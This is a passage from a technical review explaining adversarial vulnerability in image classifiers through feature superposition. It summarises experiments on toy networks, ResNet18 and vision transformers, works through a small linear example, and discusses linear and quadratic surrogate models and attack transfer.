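Another explanation is that the weakness comes from how networks store what they learn. A layer with 20 units can represent 100 features if their directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it works because most features are absent from most inputs. It also causes interference, because activating one feature partly activates those that overlap with it.

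Suppose the direction of a target feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 other features. If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.05, changing the target directly moves its reading by 0.05. Changing all the others in the right direction moves it by another 0.5. Ordinary inputs rarely activate so many interfering features at once, so training does little to discourage this interference.

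Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks on inputs with different shares of active features. When features were active less often, the networks packed more of them into each dimension and became more vulnerable. However, vulnerability dropped when features were arranged in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so it depends on more than the amount of superposition.

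Adversarial training had the reverse effect and reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, features overlapped twice as much on average in an ordinary network as in an adversarially trained one. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. The abandoned features had overlapped with other features more than the kept ones did.

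For ResNet18 on ImageNet, the evidence is less direct because Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a real network. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a combination of a few learned features. These autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately. At the last stage of ResNet18, PGD raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, but FGSM raised it only to 128. The results fit the explanation, although Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that other causes may contribute.

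Stevinson and colleagues showed the effect more precisely in their linear networks, where the correct class is the one with the largest total input. The perturbations PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those predicted from the overlaps between classes. When they gave the network as many hidden dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

A small example shows how such an attack works. Let four classes share two dimensions, and let the network compute the scores

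$$s_1 = x_1 - x_3, \qquad s_2 = x_2 - x_4, \qquad s_3 = x_3 - x_1, \qquad s_4 = x_4 - x_2.$$

The input $(0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0)$ belongs to class 1 and gives $s_1 = 0.4$ and $s_2 = 0.2$. Raising $x_2$ by 0.1 and $x_3$ by 0.15 gives $s_1 = 0.25$ and $s_2 = 0.3$. The network now predicts class 2, although $x_1$ is still the largest input. The change to $x_3$ accounts for most of the drop in $s_1 - s_2$, even though $x_3$ is evidence for neither class.

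Stevinson and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in vision transformers by inserting a narrow layer before the class scores. They compared each attack's effect on uninvolved classes with the effect that the overlaps predict. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Strong weight decay had a similar effect without an inserted layer because it made the network use fewer dimensions. As the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but they don't claim that it is necessary.

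Whether a low-degree surrogate captures this interference depends on whether the network suppresses it. In the four-class example the network is linear, so its linear approximant is exact and contains every harmful coefficient, such as the $-1$ for $x_3$ in $s_1$. A ReLU network can use negative biases to suppress weak interference. A unit with a bias of $-2$ and a standard normal input is active on only 2% of inputs, so the linear approximant gives it a slope of about 0.02. Once an attacker pushes the unit past its threshold, its actual slope is 1. Superposition with such biases would therefore create weaknesses that a linear surrogate underestimates by a factor of more than 40. A quadratic surrogate would do only somewhat better, since it explains 35% of such a unit's variance.

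The two explanations also differ on whether it helps to compute the surrogate from the weights. If shared non-robust features cause most of the transfer, attacks from a polynomial trained on labelled images should transfer about as well as attacks from one computed from the weights, provided it learns the same features. If the arrangement of overlapping features matters more, the polynomial computed from the weights should have an advantage whenever the data don't determine that arrangement. In Stevinson and colleagues' linear networks, attacks rarely transferred between separately trained networks when the inputs were independent. A linear surrogate computed from the weights of one of these networks would be identical to it, so its attacks would always transfer. MNIST digits have strong regularities, so the advantage there should be small under both explanations. A dataset with weakly related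 classes would distinguish them better.
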